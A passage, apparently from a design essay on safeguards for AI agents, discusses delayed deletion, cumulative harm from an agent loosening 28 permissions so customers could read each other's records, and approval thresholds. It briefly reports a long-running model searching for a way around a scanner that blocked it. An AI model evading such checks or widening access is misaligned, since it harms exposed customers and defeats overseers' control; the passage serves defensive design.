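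For the migration, the company could keep the old copy for 30 days after the agent asks to delete it. This requires twice the storage and may still fail if nobody notices the missing records for months. It also doesn't help with actions that have already affected other people, such as the agent's public entry in the NanoGPT contest.

A rule that checks each action separately will miss harm that builds up gradually. In the example of the 28 loosened permissions, the agent could reverse any change in seconds, so none would need confirmation. Yet customers could end up reading each other's records. The harness could require approval once the agent has changed more than five permissions, but the agent would then stop more often during legitimate repairs. A persistent agent may also look for a way around the limit, as OpenAI's long-running model did when a scanner blocked it, so the agent must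 not be able to change the limit.
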